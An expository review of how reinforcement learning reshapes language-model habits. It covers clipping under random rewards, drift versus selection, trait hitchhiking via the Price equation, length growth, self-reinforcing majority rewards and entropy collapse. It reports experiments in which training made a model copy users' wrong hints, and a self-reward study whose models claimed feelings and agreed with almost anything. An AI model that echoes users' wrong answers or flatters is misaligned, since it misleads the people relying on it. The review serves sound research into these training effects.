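Random rewards give every rollout an average advantage of zero, so without clipping the average update is zero. With clipping, once a token's probability has risen by more than 20 per cent, updates can only push it back down. A token that started at a probability of 0.85 never reaches this limit, because 1.2 × 0.85 is more than 1, but one that started at 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. Tokens that were already likely can therefore gain probability more freely than rare ones.

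Such a push is selection rather than drift, even though the reward is random. When a variant has an advantage because it is already common, population geneticists call this positive frequency-dependent selection. The push requires several updates on the same rollouts. With only one update, every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect, which is consistent with Rad and colleagues' result for small steps.

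To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, with and without clipping. The clipped runs improved consistently, as if by selection, but the results without clipping look like drift. With the clipping rule removed, the runs scattered widely and a few reached high accuracy, but they did not meaningfully improve on average. The researchers also prevented clipping by taking only one gradient step per collection of rollouts. Those runs stayed within a narrow range, although they involved an eighth as many updates.

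Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with nearly the same settings, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that clipping cannot provide a useful learning signal.

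The calculation is less convincing than the experiments. With random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero, so its effects partly cancel, while the consistent push from clipping accumulates. A push one-seventeenth the size of the noise exceeds the accumulated noise after about 17², or roughly 300, independent draws. Comparing their sizes therefore cannot rule out clipping as the cause, just as a small selection coefficient does not rule out selection outweighing genetic drift.

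Chen and colleagues find that the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, consistently fell in runs with clipping and rose in runs without it. This supports part of Shao and colleagues' explanation, that clipping concentrates the policy on what it already tends to do. The two groups disagree more about whether this concentration improves accuracy.

Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit more from random rewards because mislabelling does less damage when most rollouts are correct. Without clipping, a distilled version of Llama, Meta's open model, improved from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. Chen and colleagues' mathematical model explains why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but it cannot explain an average improvement. In its equations, the expected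 damage exactly cancels the advantage that correct rollouts would have received from accurate rewards, so correct answers have no advantage on average.

### What the gains in accuracy mean

Some of the improvement may come from memorised test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but by much less on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the model's release.

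Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Chen and colleagues found that the weaker Qwen model did not improve much even though it may have been trained on the same problems. However, the distilled Llama's base and teacher models also showed signs of contamination, so its improvement is not clear evidence against it.

Accuracy on this benchmark is also easy to change without any training. Shao and colleagues replaced the model's usual instructions with meaningless Latin placeholder text, and its accuracy rose from 49.4 to 68.8 per cent. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if researchers say reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in the prompt.

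These objections don't change the number of responses that contain Python, since a model can write more code whether it is solving a problem or recalling the answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can amplify a habit without a reward for it than that random rewards improve reasoning. The effect on accuracy depends on the habit. OLMo2-7B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used code in 98 per cent of its solutions, but only 21 per cent of those were correct, compared with 40 per cent of its solutions without code.

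In the original paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In their February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and say that random rewards can produce large gains that don't reflect "genuine capability improvements". *Checking the Checkers*, published eight months later, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations. It treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

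### Telling drift from selection

A habit can become common in a single run whether or not the reward favoured it. Repeating the run with different seeds helps, because selection moves the habit in the same direction each time, while the direction of drift varies. Under drift, the average change in log-odds across seeds should be close to zero. If the log-odds change by an average of 0.5 across eight runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4/√8, or 0.14. The average is then about 3.5 standard errors from zero, so drift is an unlikely explanation.

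The comparison should use log-odds, because averaging prevalence across runs can make drift look like selection. If a habit starts at 5 per cent and drift scatters its log-odds with a standard deviation of 1, the average log-odds does not change, but the average prevalence rises to about 7 per cent because a rare habit has more room to rise than to fall. Changing the seed should also change every random factor that could affect the habit, including the order of the prompts. If every run uses the same order, a chance effect of that order will look like selection.

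The history of a single run may still help distinguish selection from drift. English also has only one history, so in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (2017), Newberry, Ahern and colleagues used a test from population genetics, the frequency increment test, to study changes in past-tense verbs, such as the shift from "dived" to "dove". The test divides each change in frequency by √(p(1 − p)t), where p is the previous frequency and t is the time since it was measured. Under drift, the rescaled changes average zero and have roughly equal variance, so a t-test can check whether they lean in one direction. For most of the verbs, the researchers could not rule out drift.

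The test needs a small adjustment for a policy. In the idealised calculation above, the variance of each change in log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), so the change in log-odds, rather than the change in prevalence, should be divided by √(p(1 − p)t). If the rescaled changes have a mean of half their standard deviation, ten intervals give a t-statistic of 1.6, too small to reject drift at the usual 5 per cent level. Twenty-five intervals give 2.5, which is large enough.

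Real training runs violate some of the test's assumptions. Many optimisers carry part of each step over into the next, so successive changes are not independent, and drift can look directional when checkpoints are close together. Estimating a habit's prevalence from a sample of responses also adds noise. With 500 responses and a prevalence of 50 per cent, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, which could hide a small change between checkpoints.

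Both methods can detect a consistent push, but neither can identify its source. In Shao and colleagues' clipped runs, they would probably have detected selection for Python code even though the reward was random. A control group trained on random rewards can help distinguish the effects of the reward from those of the algorithm. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls for research on reasoning, and they would work equally well for habits. If a habit grows as much with random rewards as with the real ones, the algorithm is probably the cause. If it grows only with the real rewards, and consistently across seeds, the reward is responsible, because it favours either the habit itself or something that tends to come with it.

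## Habits that spread because they accompany rewarded behaviour

Training can make a habit more common even when the reward doesn't score it. Suppose a program rewards only correct final answers, and the model happens to use a certain metaphor more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. Deleting the metaphor would not change any response's score. Training still makes the metaphor more common, because the advantage applies to the whole response, including the metaphor.

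Animal breeders see the same effect. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting them only for tameness. Within a few generations, as Soubki and colleagues recount, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter, wider snouts. Biologists call this a correlated response to selection. (Some of them argue that the founding foxes, which came from fur farms, already carried some of these traits.)

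A correlated response can occur because one gene affects both tameness and ears, or because a gene for ears lies close to a gene for tameness on the same chromosome, so offspring usually inherit both variants together. Geneticists use the word "hitchhiking" only for the second case. Language models have rough counterparts of both. The parameters that make correct answers more likely may also make the metaphor more likely, or the metaphor and the correct answer may occur in the same responses. Soubki and colleagues call both "trait hitchhiking".

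### How common a hitchhiker can become

Suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt are correct, and a particular metaphor appears in 60 per cent of the correct answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The metaphor then appears in half of all answers. Answers with it are correct 60 per cent of the time and answers without it 40 per cent, which gives the metaphor a reward gap of 0.2 even though the metaphor itself is not rewarded.

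Under the replicator equation, training removes wrong answers without changing the mix among correct ones. The metaphor therefore stops spreading at 60 per cent, its share of the correct answers. As accuracy rises, the gap in average reward between answers with and without the metaphor shrinks, reaching 0.07 at 90 per cent accuracy. If the metaphor itself earned reward, the gap would not disappear, and the metaphor would keep spreading towards 100 per cent.

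The softmax rule has no such limit, because it reinforces the more common of two equally rewarded kinds of response more strongly. Correct answers with the metaphor start at 30 per cent of all responses and correct answers without it at 20 per cent, and the gap between them grows. In the table, each of the four combinations of correctness and metaphor has its own logit.

| Accuracy | Prevalence of the metaphor, replicator equation | Prevalence of the metaphor, softmax rule |
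|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 58% | 72% |
| 99% | 60% | 91% |

With large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves through these values, but not the values. A modest association with correct answers can therefore make a habit pervasive, at least in this idealised policy.

### A reward model that has learned a proxy

When the reward comes from a model, it is harder to classify a habit as directly rewarded or as only accompanying rewarded behaviour. Suppose annotators preferred well-organised answers, many of which contained lists, and the reward model learned to score lists higher. Lists only accompanied good organisation in the annotators' choices. But adding list markers to an otherwise identical answer now raises its score, so the reward favours lists directly during policy training.

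Training follows the reward model's score, whether or not anyone wanted lists. Even if every answer became well organised, the reward model would still give higher scores to those with lists. A developer could reduce this pressure by correcting the reward model, but in the metaphor's case, the reward contains no error to correct. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that show an unwanted habit, although they did not test this.

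Their opening example shows how easily the two cases can be confused. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long. In 1982 Malte Andersson trimmed the tails of some males and glued the feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully, but Andersson found no evidence that tail length affected other survival-related tasks. For instance, males with shortened tails held their territories just as long.

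Soubki and colleagues treat the long tail as a hitchhiker, a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it. But in the experiment, gluing on feathers changed the females' choices, which shows that mating selects for the tail directly. The females are like a reward model that has learned to give lists higher scores. Soubki and colleagues define a hitchhiker as a trait "not explicitly targeted by the reward function". That definition is clear when the reward function is a program that checks answers, but not when it is a learned reward model, which has no explicit target.

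### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that covers direct and indirect selection alike. Soubki and colleagues show that it also holds for a language model. Let P(x, y) be the probability of drawing prompt x and response y, and let h(x, y) measure the habit in that response. For a habit that is present or absent, h is 1 or 0. The average level of the habit is H = E[h], where E denotes an average over P. The derivation has four steps:

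1. An update multiplies each pair's probability by some factor w(x, y). The new probabilities must still add up to 1, so E[w] = 1.
2. The update may also change a pair's habit score from h to h + Δh. The new average level is then E[w(h + Δh)], still averaging over the old probabilities.
3. Subtracting the old level gives ΔH = E[wh] − E[h] + E[wΔh].
4. Because E[w] = 1, the first two terms equal E[wh] − E[w]E[h], which is the covariance of w and h.

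The result is

ΔH = Cov(w, h) + E[wΔh]

The covariance is called the selection term, and the other term is called the transmission term. For example, a model might have four equally likely responses, the first two of which contain the metaphor. An update multiplies their probabilities by 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. The metaphor's prevalence rises from 50 to 55 per cent, and the covariance is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05. The metaphor becomes more common even though only one of the two responses containing it becomes more likely.

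In biology, the transmission term covers systematic differences between parents and offspring, such as those caused by mutation. For a language model, the term is zero whenever each prompt-response pair keeps the same habit score after the update. This is true of any habit that a fixed rule can detect in the text, such as flattery, because the score doesn't depend on which version of the model produced the response. The term can be nonzero if researchers measure the habit inside the network, because the same text can produce different internal activity after an update. It can also be nonzero if they replace the judge partway through training.

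Biologists sometimes split the selection term into selection between groups and selection within them, as *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) does for human institutions. If each prompt counts as a group, the between-group part is always zero, because the probabilities of the responses to each prompt add up to 1 before and after the update. A metaphor can therefore spread only if responses that use it gain probability relative to other responses to the same prompt, even if it is common on easy prompts that earn high rewards.

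The covariance theorem for KL-penalised training is the Price equation applied to one large jump, from the reference model to the optimum.

### Three experiments

Soubki and colleagues began with a policy small enough that they could calculate everything exactly. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, all equally likely at the start. Each action had a random quality and earned a reward of either 0 or 1, with higher quality making a 1 more likely. The researchers also gave some actions a trait that had no effect on the reward. A parameter γ set how strongly the trait was associated with quality. They trained the policy with GRPO for 2,000 updates and repeated the process with five random seeds.

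The trait became more common when γ was positive and less common when it was negative, although the rewards were the same in every condition. An imperfect association can still have a large effect. For example, when half of the actions have the trait and γ is 0.5, the trait's prevalence will reach about 83 per cent if training ends with all the probability on the best action for each prompt.

The second experiment tested sycophancy in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model. The researchers asked it four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a user's hint, such as "My guess is B." Depending on the condition, the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and a control condition had no hints. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, and each update used eight responses to each of 16 new questions.

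To measure sycophancy, they used 512 other questions, each in two versions that suggested different wrong options. The score was how much more often the model chose the first wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the other one. A model that ignores hints scores 0 and one that always copies them scores 1. A general preference for one option, such as B, therefore doesn't count as sycophancy.

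When hints were right half the time, one run in three ended with the model following almost every wrong hint. When they were right 75 or 90 per cent of the time, two runs in three did. By the end of training, the hints had almost no influence in the 10 and 25 per cent conditions or in the control, where the model learned to answer 99 per cent of questions correctly without a hint. Copying therefore appeared only where it was rewarded more often than random guessing, which is right 25 per cent of the time.

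For the Price estimate, the researchers sampled responses before each update and calculated how much the update changed each response's probability. They then added up the covariances to estimate the total change in sycophancy. Averaged over the three runs in each condition, the final estimate was within 0.016 of the change they measured directly from separate responses.

The fit is close, but copying hints is not much like a fox's floppy ears, because copying a correct hint earns the reward rather than just accompanying the behaviour that does. The model then copies wrong hints too, which earns it nothing, so the habit is closer to a learned shortcut that transfers from some prompts to others.

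GRPO may also explain why some of these runs never recovered. Once the model copies almost every hint, its eight responses to a question are usually all right or all wrong, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Since runs in the same condition ended so differently, chance early in training probably helped determine which ones reached this point.

The third experiment tracked habits inside a network, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as it learned to solve school mathematics problems. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They chose 15 features based on their correlation with correct answers before training: the five most positive, the five most negative and five with almost no correlation. They scored each response on a feature by taking the feature's highest activation anywhere in the response.

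They made the transmission term vanish by measuring the features at one layer and training only the layers after it, so a given text produced the same feature scores throughout training. Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, while the uncorrelated ones mostly stayed near their starting levels. The covariance estimates predicted the change at each update with a correlation of 0.98 and a regression slope of 1.02, where a perfect match would give 1 for both.

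Most of the change in the features happened in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The initial correlations therefore predicted the direction of change better than its size. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the earlier layers made the features easier to measure than they would be in ordinary training. If all layers can change, a feature may come to represent something else, so researchers would have to check repeatedly that they were still measuring the same thing.

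### An account of the change, not a forecast

The main objection to all three results is that the Price equation is an identity. If the habit score is fixed, the equation holds for any update, including one that maximises a random reward, so no experiment could have contradicted it. The close agreement shows that sampling can estimate the covariance accurately. That was not guaranteed, because the ratio of two probabilities for a whole response can be very noisy. In the small exact policy, estimates from 64 or more samples per update ended within 0.0052 of the true change, while those from smaller samples were off by up to 0.024.

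Calculating w also requires the updated model, and anyone who has that model can count how often the habit appears. Soubki and colleagues agree that the equation is a form of accounting and not a way to predict training, but they say it still makes explicit how optimising a reward can change traits outside it. Forecasting, they say, would require a "closure", an extra assumption that links the covariance at later updates to quantities researchers can measure now. They offer their experiments as a starting point.

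The simplest closure is to assume that each response's probability grows in proportion to its advantage A, so that w = 1 + ηA. For a habit that is present or absent, this gives

ΔH = η·Cov(A, h) = ηg·p(1 − p)

which is the replicator equation again. Reflection AI's forecasting rule, which follows the softmax gradient, is a different closure.

The equation also does not identify the cause of a change. Soubki and colleagues count an untargeted trait as a hitchhiker whenever its covariances with w have a nonzero average over training. That definition would include a habit that spread through drift, as well as the increase in Python code when Shao and colleagues trained a model on random rewards, which did not depend on its responses. To show that a habit spread because it accompanies rewarded behaviour, researchers still need repeated runs and a random-reward control.

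### When the covariance with reward has the wrong sign

A habit can spread even if it is less common in high-scoring responses, so replacing w with the reward can predict the wrong direction. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) found this in *Steepest Paths First*, where they trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO in three settings. In all three, longer responses to the same prompt were slightly less likely to earn the reward, but responses became longer in two of them.

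| Setting | Covariance of log length and reward | Change in mean length |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, no separate thinking phase | −0.004 | From 585 to 964 tokens by step 10 |
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | −0.003 to −0.006 | 3.2 times as long |
| Mathematics with a 32-token limit | −0.006 to −0.007 | From 29 to 8 tokens by step 5 |

Lin and colleagues' explanation is that a network's outputs are much more sensitive to some changes in its parameters than to others. They divide the possible changes into independent directions. For direction k, let zₖ and rₖ describe how closely length and reward are associated with movement in that direction, and let μₖ be the sensitivity of the policy to it. Then

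Cov(length, reward) = Σ zₖrₖ + remainder

initial change in length = Σ μₖzₖrₖ

The remainder is the part of the association that no small change in the parameters can reproduce. The covariance weights all directions equally, whereas ordinary gradient ascent gives more weight to sensitive directions.

Suppose one direction has a sensitivity of 50 and a product zₖrₖ of +0.001, while the others have a sensitivity of 1 and products that add up to −0.005. With no remainder, the covariance is −0.004. The initial change in length is 50 × 0.001 − 0.005, or +0.045, so responses become longer even though the covariance is negative. In the model, the most sensitive direction was 10 to 100 times as sensitive as a typical one.

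Lin and colleagues note the resemblance to an equation that the geneticist Russell Lande used for correlated responses, Δz̄ = Gβ. Δz̄ is the change in each trait's average value, β is how strongly selection favours each trait directly, and G describes how much the traits vary together genetically. In the fox experiment, β would be zero for ears, but ears would still change because the entry in G that connects them with tameness would not be zero. A language model's sensitive directions similarly link habits that the reward does not link.

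In all three settings, the researchers correctly predicted from the untrained model alone whether responses would become longer or shorter. But when they reconstructed the first training step on the mathematics problems, they found that it slightly shortened the responses, which later grew longer. They attribute the later growth to pushes in the sensitive directions, which added up over the first 20 steps while pushes in other directions partly cancelled. The evidence is also limited to three settings and one small model.

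By calculation, giving the sensitive directions less weight in the first update would remove 85 to 87 per cent of the predicted increase in length but keep 87 to 96 per cent of the predicted gain in accuracy. This suggests that most of the extra length is not needed for the gain in accuracy. The two were harder to separate in actual training. Mild damping of these directions shortened responses with little loss of accuracy, but strong damping reduced accuracy considerably.

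Another of their tests shows why a correlation is weak evidence of a cause. Instead of training the model with rewards, they shifted its parameters once along the most sensitive direction, by an amount taken from a trained model. Responses became 4.2 times as long, and accuracy on new problems rose by 13.8 percentage points, even though longer responses had been less accurate than shorter ones to the same prompt. The added length may not have caused the improvement, because the shift also made the model more likely to use words that introduce a new step or reconsider an earlier one.

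Covariance with reward predicted changes in formatting and length well in Wang and colleagues' experiments with altered reward models. But when the association is weak, as it was for length here, differences in sensitivity can reverse the result.

### Separating the pressures on a trait

The Price equation combines every cause of reweighting into a single covariance, so other researchers are trying to measure the causes separately. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait directly. The researchers report testing it on several reinforcement learning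 pipelines and models. They argue that such measurements would give researchers a common basis for comparing explanations of how traits spread, which so far have been mostly qualitative.

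## How a model's own outputs reinforce its habits

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data. Each update changes which responses the policy generates, and the next update can reinforce only those responses. If an update makes a habit slightly more common, the habit appears in more rollouts at the next step and can be reinforced more often.

This loop starts slowly for rare habits. If a habit appears in 0.1 per cent of rollouts, only 1.6 per cent of 16-rollout groups contain it. That share rises to 15 per cent when the habit appears in 1 per cent of rollouts, and to 81 per cent when it appears in 10 per cent.

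SFT on a fixed dataset has no such loop. Suppose a share q of the examples show the habit. Each example with the habit raises its log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, and each one without it lowers them in proportion to p, so the average push is q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p. Under the softmax rule, the push from reinforcement learning is proportional to g·p(1 − p). If q is 10 per cent, p is 0.1 per cent and g is 1, these come to 0.099 and 0.001, so SFT starts about a hundred times faster. But SFT stops raising the habit's rate at 10 per cent, its share of the dataset, whereas reinforcement learning keeps raising it.

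How the loop develops depends on the reward gap. If the gap stays constant, the habit's growth only compounds, as it does under steady selection. If the gap widens as the habit becomes more common, being common becomes an advantage, and two runs that start slightly apart can end at opposite extremes. The judge may also change along with the policy, so a habit that earned reward early in training may lose it later.

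### One format out of several

Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so it is usually hard to tell which habits a model acquired in pretraining. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions with recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain code in two different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains ordinary language. They then trained the models on school mathematics problems, mainly with PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO is based, using a reward that depended only on the final answer.

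A model with 150 million parameters, pretrained on all three sets, switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within one pass through the problems. Its accuracy rose most during the switch. But by the end of training, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was correct had fallen slightly.

A format could win even if it was less common or less accurate than another at the start. In one small model, 62 per cent of responses initially used OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28 per cent used TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's won. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's won and overall accuracy dropped.

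The softmax rule pushes common responses up more, which can produce such a result if the two formats are almost equally accurate. Suppose the more common format is right 29 per cent of the time, the other is right 30 per cent of the time, and the 10 per cent of responses in neither format are always wrong. The more common format's logit then rises 1.6 times as fast as the other's.

This explanation does not fit a 1-billion-parameter model, which settled on ordinary language although that was its rarest format and the TinyGSM format was initially more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at reaching correct answers in ordinary language. If so, the reward gap that decided the outcome developed during training, and a forecast based on the initial gap would have been wrong.

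Training also narrowed choices within a format. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first mixed different kinds of quotation marks around the descriptions in its code, then settled on one. The choice cannot affect whether the code gives the right answer, so the kind it settled on must have appeared alongside something useful, gained from already being more common, or spread by chance.

Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which weakens the loop. In each round, the current model generated 64 solutions per problem, and the researchers fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the correct ones. The models shifted only mildly towards one format. The researchers think this is probably because each round restarted from the original model. Removing duplicate solutions may also have limited the shift, since it stops a format from gaining weight through repetition. The comparison with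 PPO is imperfect because expert iteration also improved accuracy less.

A model can keep more than one format when different formats suit different prompts. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B two ways of solving arithmetic puzzles. Working forwards suits puzzles where the result is unknown, and working backwards suits those where the starting number is unknown. After SFT, the model chose between the methods at random. Through GRPO on harder puzzles, it learned to match the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy reached at least 95 per cent. Models that had learned only to work forwards levelled off at about 60 per cent, and those that had learned only to work backwards levelled off at about 50 per cent.

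When 75 or 90 per cent of the training puzzles required finding a result, the model worked forwards in about the same percentage of its responses. A habit can therefore appear in most responses because it suits most of the training prompts, while the model still uses the alternative on other prompts.

### Rewards for being common

Some training methods make the reward itself depend on prevalence. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) needs no correct answers, because it rewards whichever answer is most frequent in a group of rollouts. *Co-RL* (2026) analyses this kind of reward for a question with two possible answers. If the first has probability p, then

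dp/dt = η·p(1 − p)·G(p)

where G(p) is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. For groups of three rollouts, the general formula reduces to

G(p) = √2·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

G is 0.035 at a probability of 55 per cent and 0.133 at 75 per cent, so the leading answer gains log-odds faster as its lead grows, up to about 79 per cent. Above that, G shrinks because more and more groups are unanimous. At 45 per cent, G is −0.035. An answer that starts at 55 per cent therefore moves towards 100 per cent, and one that starts at 45 per cent moves towards zero, whether or not it is correct. With an accurate checker, the correct answer would gain from any starting point above zero.

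Chance matters more under a majority reward than under a fixed one. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) shows that the outcome remains random even when training steps are small, because the samples determine the reward. Sampling more answers per prompt gives a more reliable estimate of the current majority, but it does not prevent the policy from settling on wrong answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that using 16 or more rollouts per prompt made performance collapse sooner.

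Because a model uses the same parameters for every question, training can spread one answer across many questions. An earlier finding was that training without correct answers was stable on 128 or fewer problems but consistently went wrong on 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) proposes that each problem pushes the parameters partly in a shared direction, and that with enough problems the combined push moves all of them towards a common answer. Removing the shared direction prevented this collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory could rank runs by risk, but its yes-or-no predictions were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time.

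Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer can still improve it, even when some of those answers are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that TTRL, which uses this reward, raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. This works because wrong votes on different prompts push the shared parameters in different directions and largely cancel out. Even flipping up to 30 per cent of correct labels at random left the direction of the update unchanged. The direction was measurably worse when rewards favoured the same kind of response on every prompt, such as confident answers or those a reward model preferred. A reward model's preference for a metaphor is this kind of error, and averaging over more prompts does not remove it because it pushes the same way wherever the metaphor can appear.

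### When the policy is also the judge

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, score its own answers during GRPO. The 2,400 training prompts were mostly about the model itself and included questions about AI risk, its welfare and moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong used a follow-up message to ask the model for a reward from 0 to 9, without giving criteria. In 30 runs, Zhong simply asked for a grade. In another 30, Zhong told the model that it was in training and could use the reward to shape itself. Each run had 600 steps, with four groups of 16 rollouts per step.

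All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet they all ended up somewhat different. Some of the trained models claimed human-like feelings, one style was that of a Party loyalist, and another was hyphenated nonsense. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, while trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China".

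The rating message was rewarded only for containing a valid number, so the model got no extra reward for rating itself highly. But the same parameters produced the answers and the ratings, so an update that changed one could also change the other. GRPO would also have magnified small differences between ratings. In a sample of 248 self-gradings before training, 71 named a single number, and 42 of those were 9s. If a group receives fifteen 9s and one 8, the 8 has an advantage of −3.9, the same as a 0 would have in its place.

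Because the runs shared a starting point and a prompt order, they probably began to diverge through chance differences in the sampled answers and ratings, which the loop then reinforced. A preference the model already had would have pushed every run the same way. There may have been one such push, because the untrained model always denied being conscious or having feelings, while many trained versions claimed consciousness or feelings. However, Zhong found that many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question.

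Zhong calls the work "mostly a toy project" and did not test most of the design choices separately. Researchers could measure how much the changing judge contributed by comparing these runs with runs rated by a frozen copy of the original model. If the runs with the frozen judge also produced 60 different personas, random variation and GRPO's magnification of small differences would be enough to explain them.

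### Why variety declines

Researchers usually track the loss of variety through the policy's entropy, H, which is the average of −ln π over the tokens it generates. Entropy is zero when the policy is certain of every next token.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models of 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run and continued towards zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73 per cent of the loss of entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy R followed the curve

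R = −a·exp(H) + b

with a and b fitted to each model and dataset. If the curve holds, accuracy cannot rise above b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero.

The fall in entropy has a simple cause, which *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives step by step. Raising the logit of token a changes the entropy at a rate of −π(a)(ln π(a) + H). An update changes each logit by some amount Δz, and adding up the effects gives

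ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π, Δz)

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. Under the softmax rule, Δz is ηπA, so

ΔH ≈ −η·Cov(ln π, πA)

Entropy therefore falls when tokens that are already likely also have higher advantages. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. Early on, this is partly because the model's likelier answers are more often right.

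For a habit that is either present or absent, the formula becomes ΔH ≈ −p(1 − p)·L·ΔL, where p is the habit's prevalence and L is its log-odds. L is negative below 50 per cent prevalence, so this entropy rises as the habit spreads from 1 to 50 per cent of responses. A developer who watches only for falling entropy would miss the spread until the habit passed 50 per cent.

*ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that the narrowing compounds because each update samples from a policy that the previous update has already narrowed. Policy gradient can raise entropy without an explicit bonus, although the paper states otherwise. Reinforcing a rare token with a high advantage raises entropy, and entropy also rose in Chen and colleagues' random-reward runs when they removed clipping. The covariance formula predicts neither this rise nor the fall in entropy with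 clipping, because random advantages have no average association with probability. Chen and colleagues cite this mismatch as evidence that the formula is incomplete.

They also question whether low entropy causes poor performance. The curve that Cui and colleagues fitted doesn't show whether it does, because entropy and accuracy both change during training. The guide *What Broke & Why* describes runs in which low entropy accompanied useful sharpening, and another in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated. The evidence for a different problem is clearer. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the models that lost the most entropy also had the least reliable confidence in their answers.

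### Whether training creates new strategies

If training only amplified what a model already did, a habit absent at the start would never appear. Consistent with this, Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new reasoning patterns emerge, even in models that started with only one of two methods and would have benefited from developing the other.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe reached a different conclusion in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained a small model to replace short strings of symbols with single symbols, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens. The usual step-by-step solution to harder problems did not fit within that limit, so the model had to combine steps. At each of the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 16 problems, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After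 GRPO, the model could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts.

Single steps became more reliable first, and new shortcuts that merged several steps overtook them only after about 12,500 iterations. Each update changes what the policy is likely to try next, so once short combinations are common, the policy can discover longer ones.

The same approach worked with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. At four difficulty levels that required shortcuts, the model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. Before GRPO, the model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one kind of shortcut that training had never required.

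These results are consistent with the rule that a response with zero probability stays at zero. Abdulsalam and colleagues say that training built the strategies from weak components, and that strategies did not emerge reliably when the relevant steps rarely appeared one after another in pretraining. A habit can therefore be absent from thousands of sampled responses and still develop later if its components are common and the reward favours intermediate forms.

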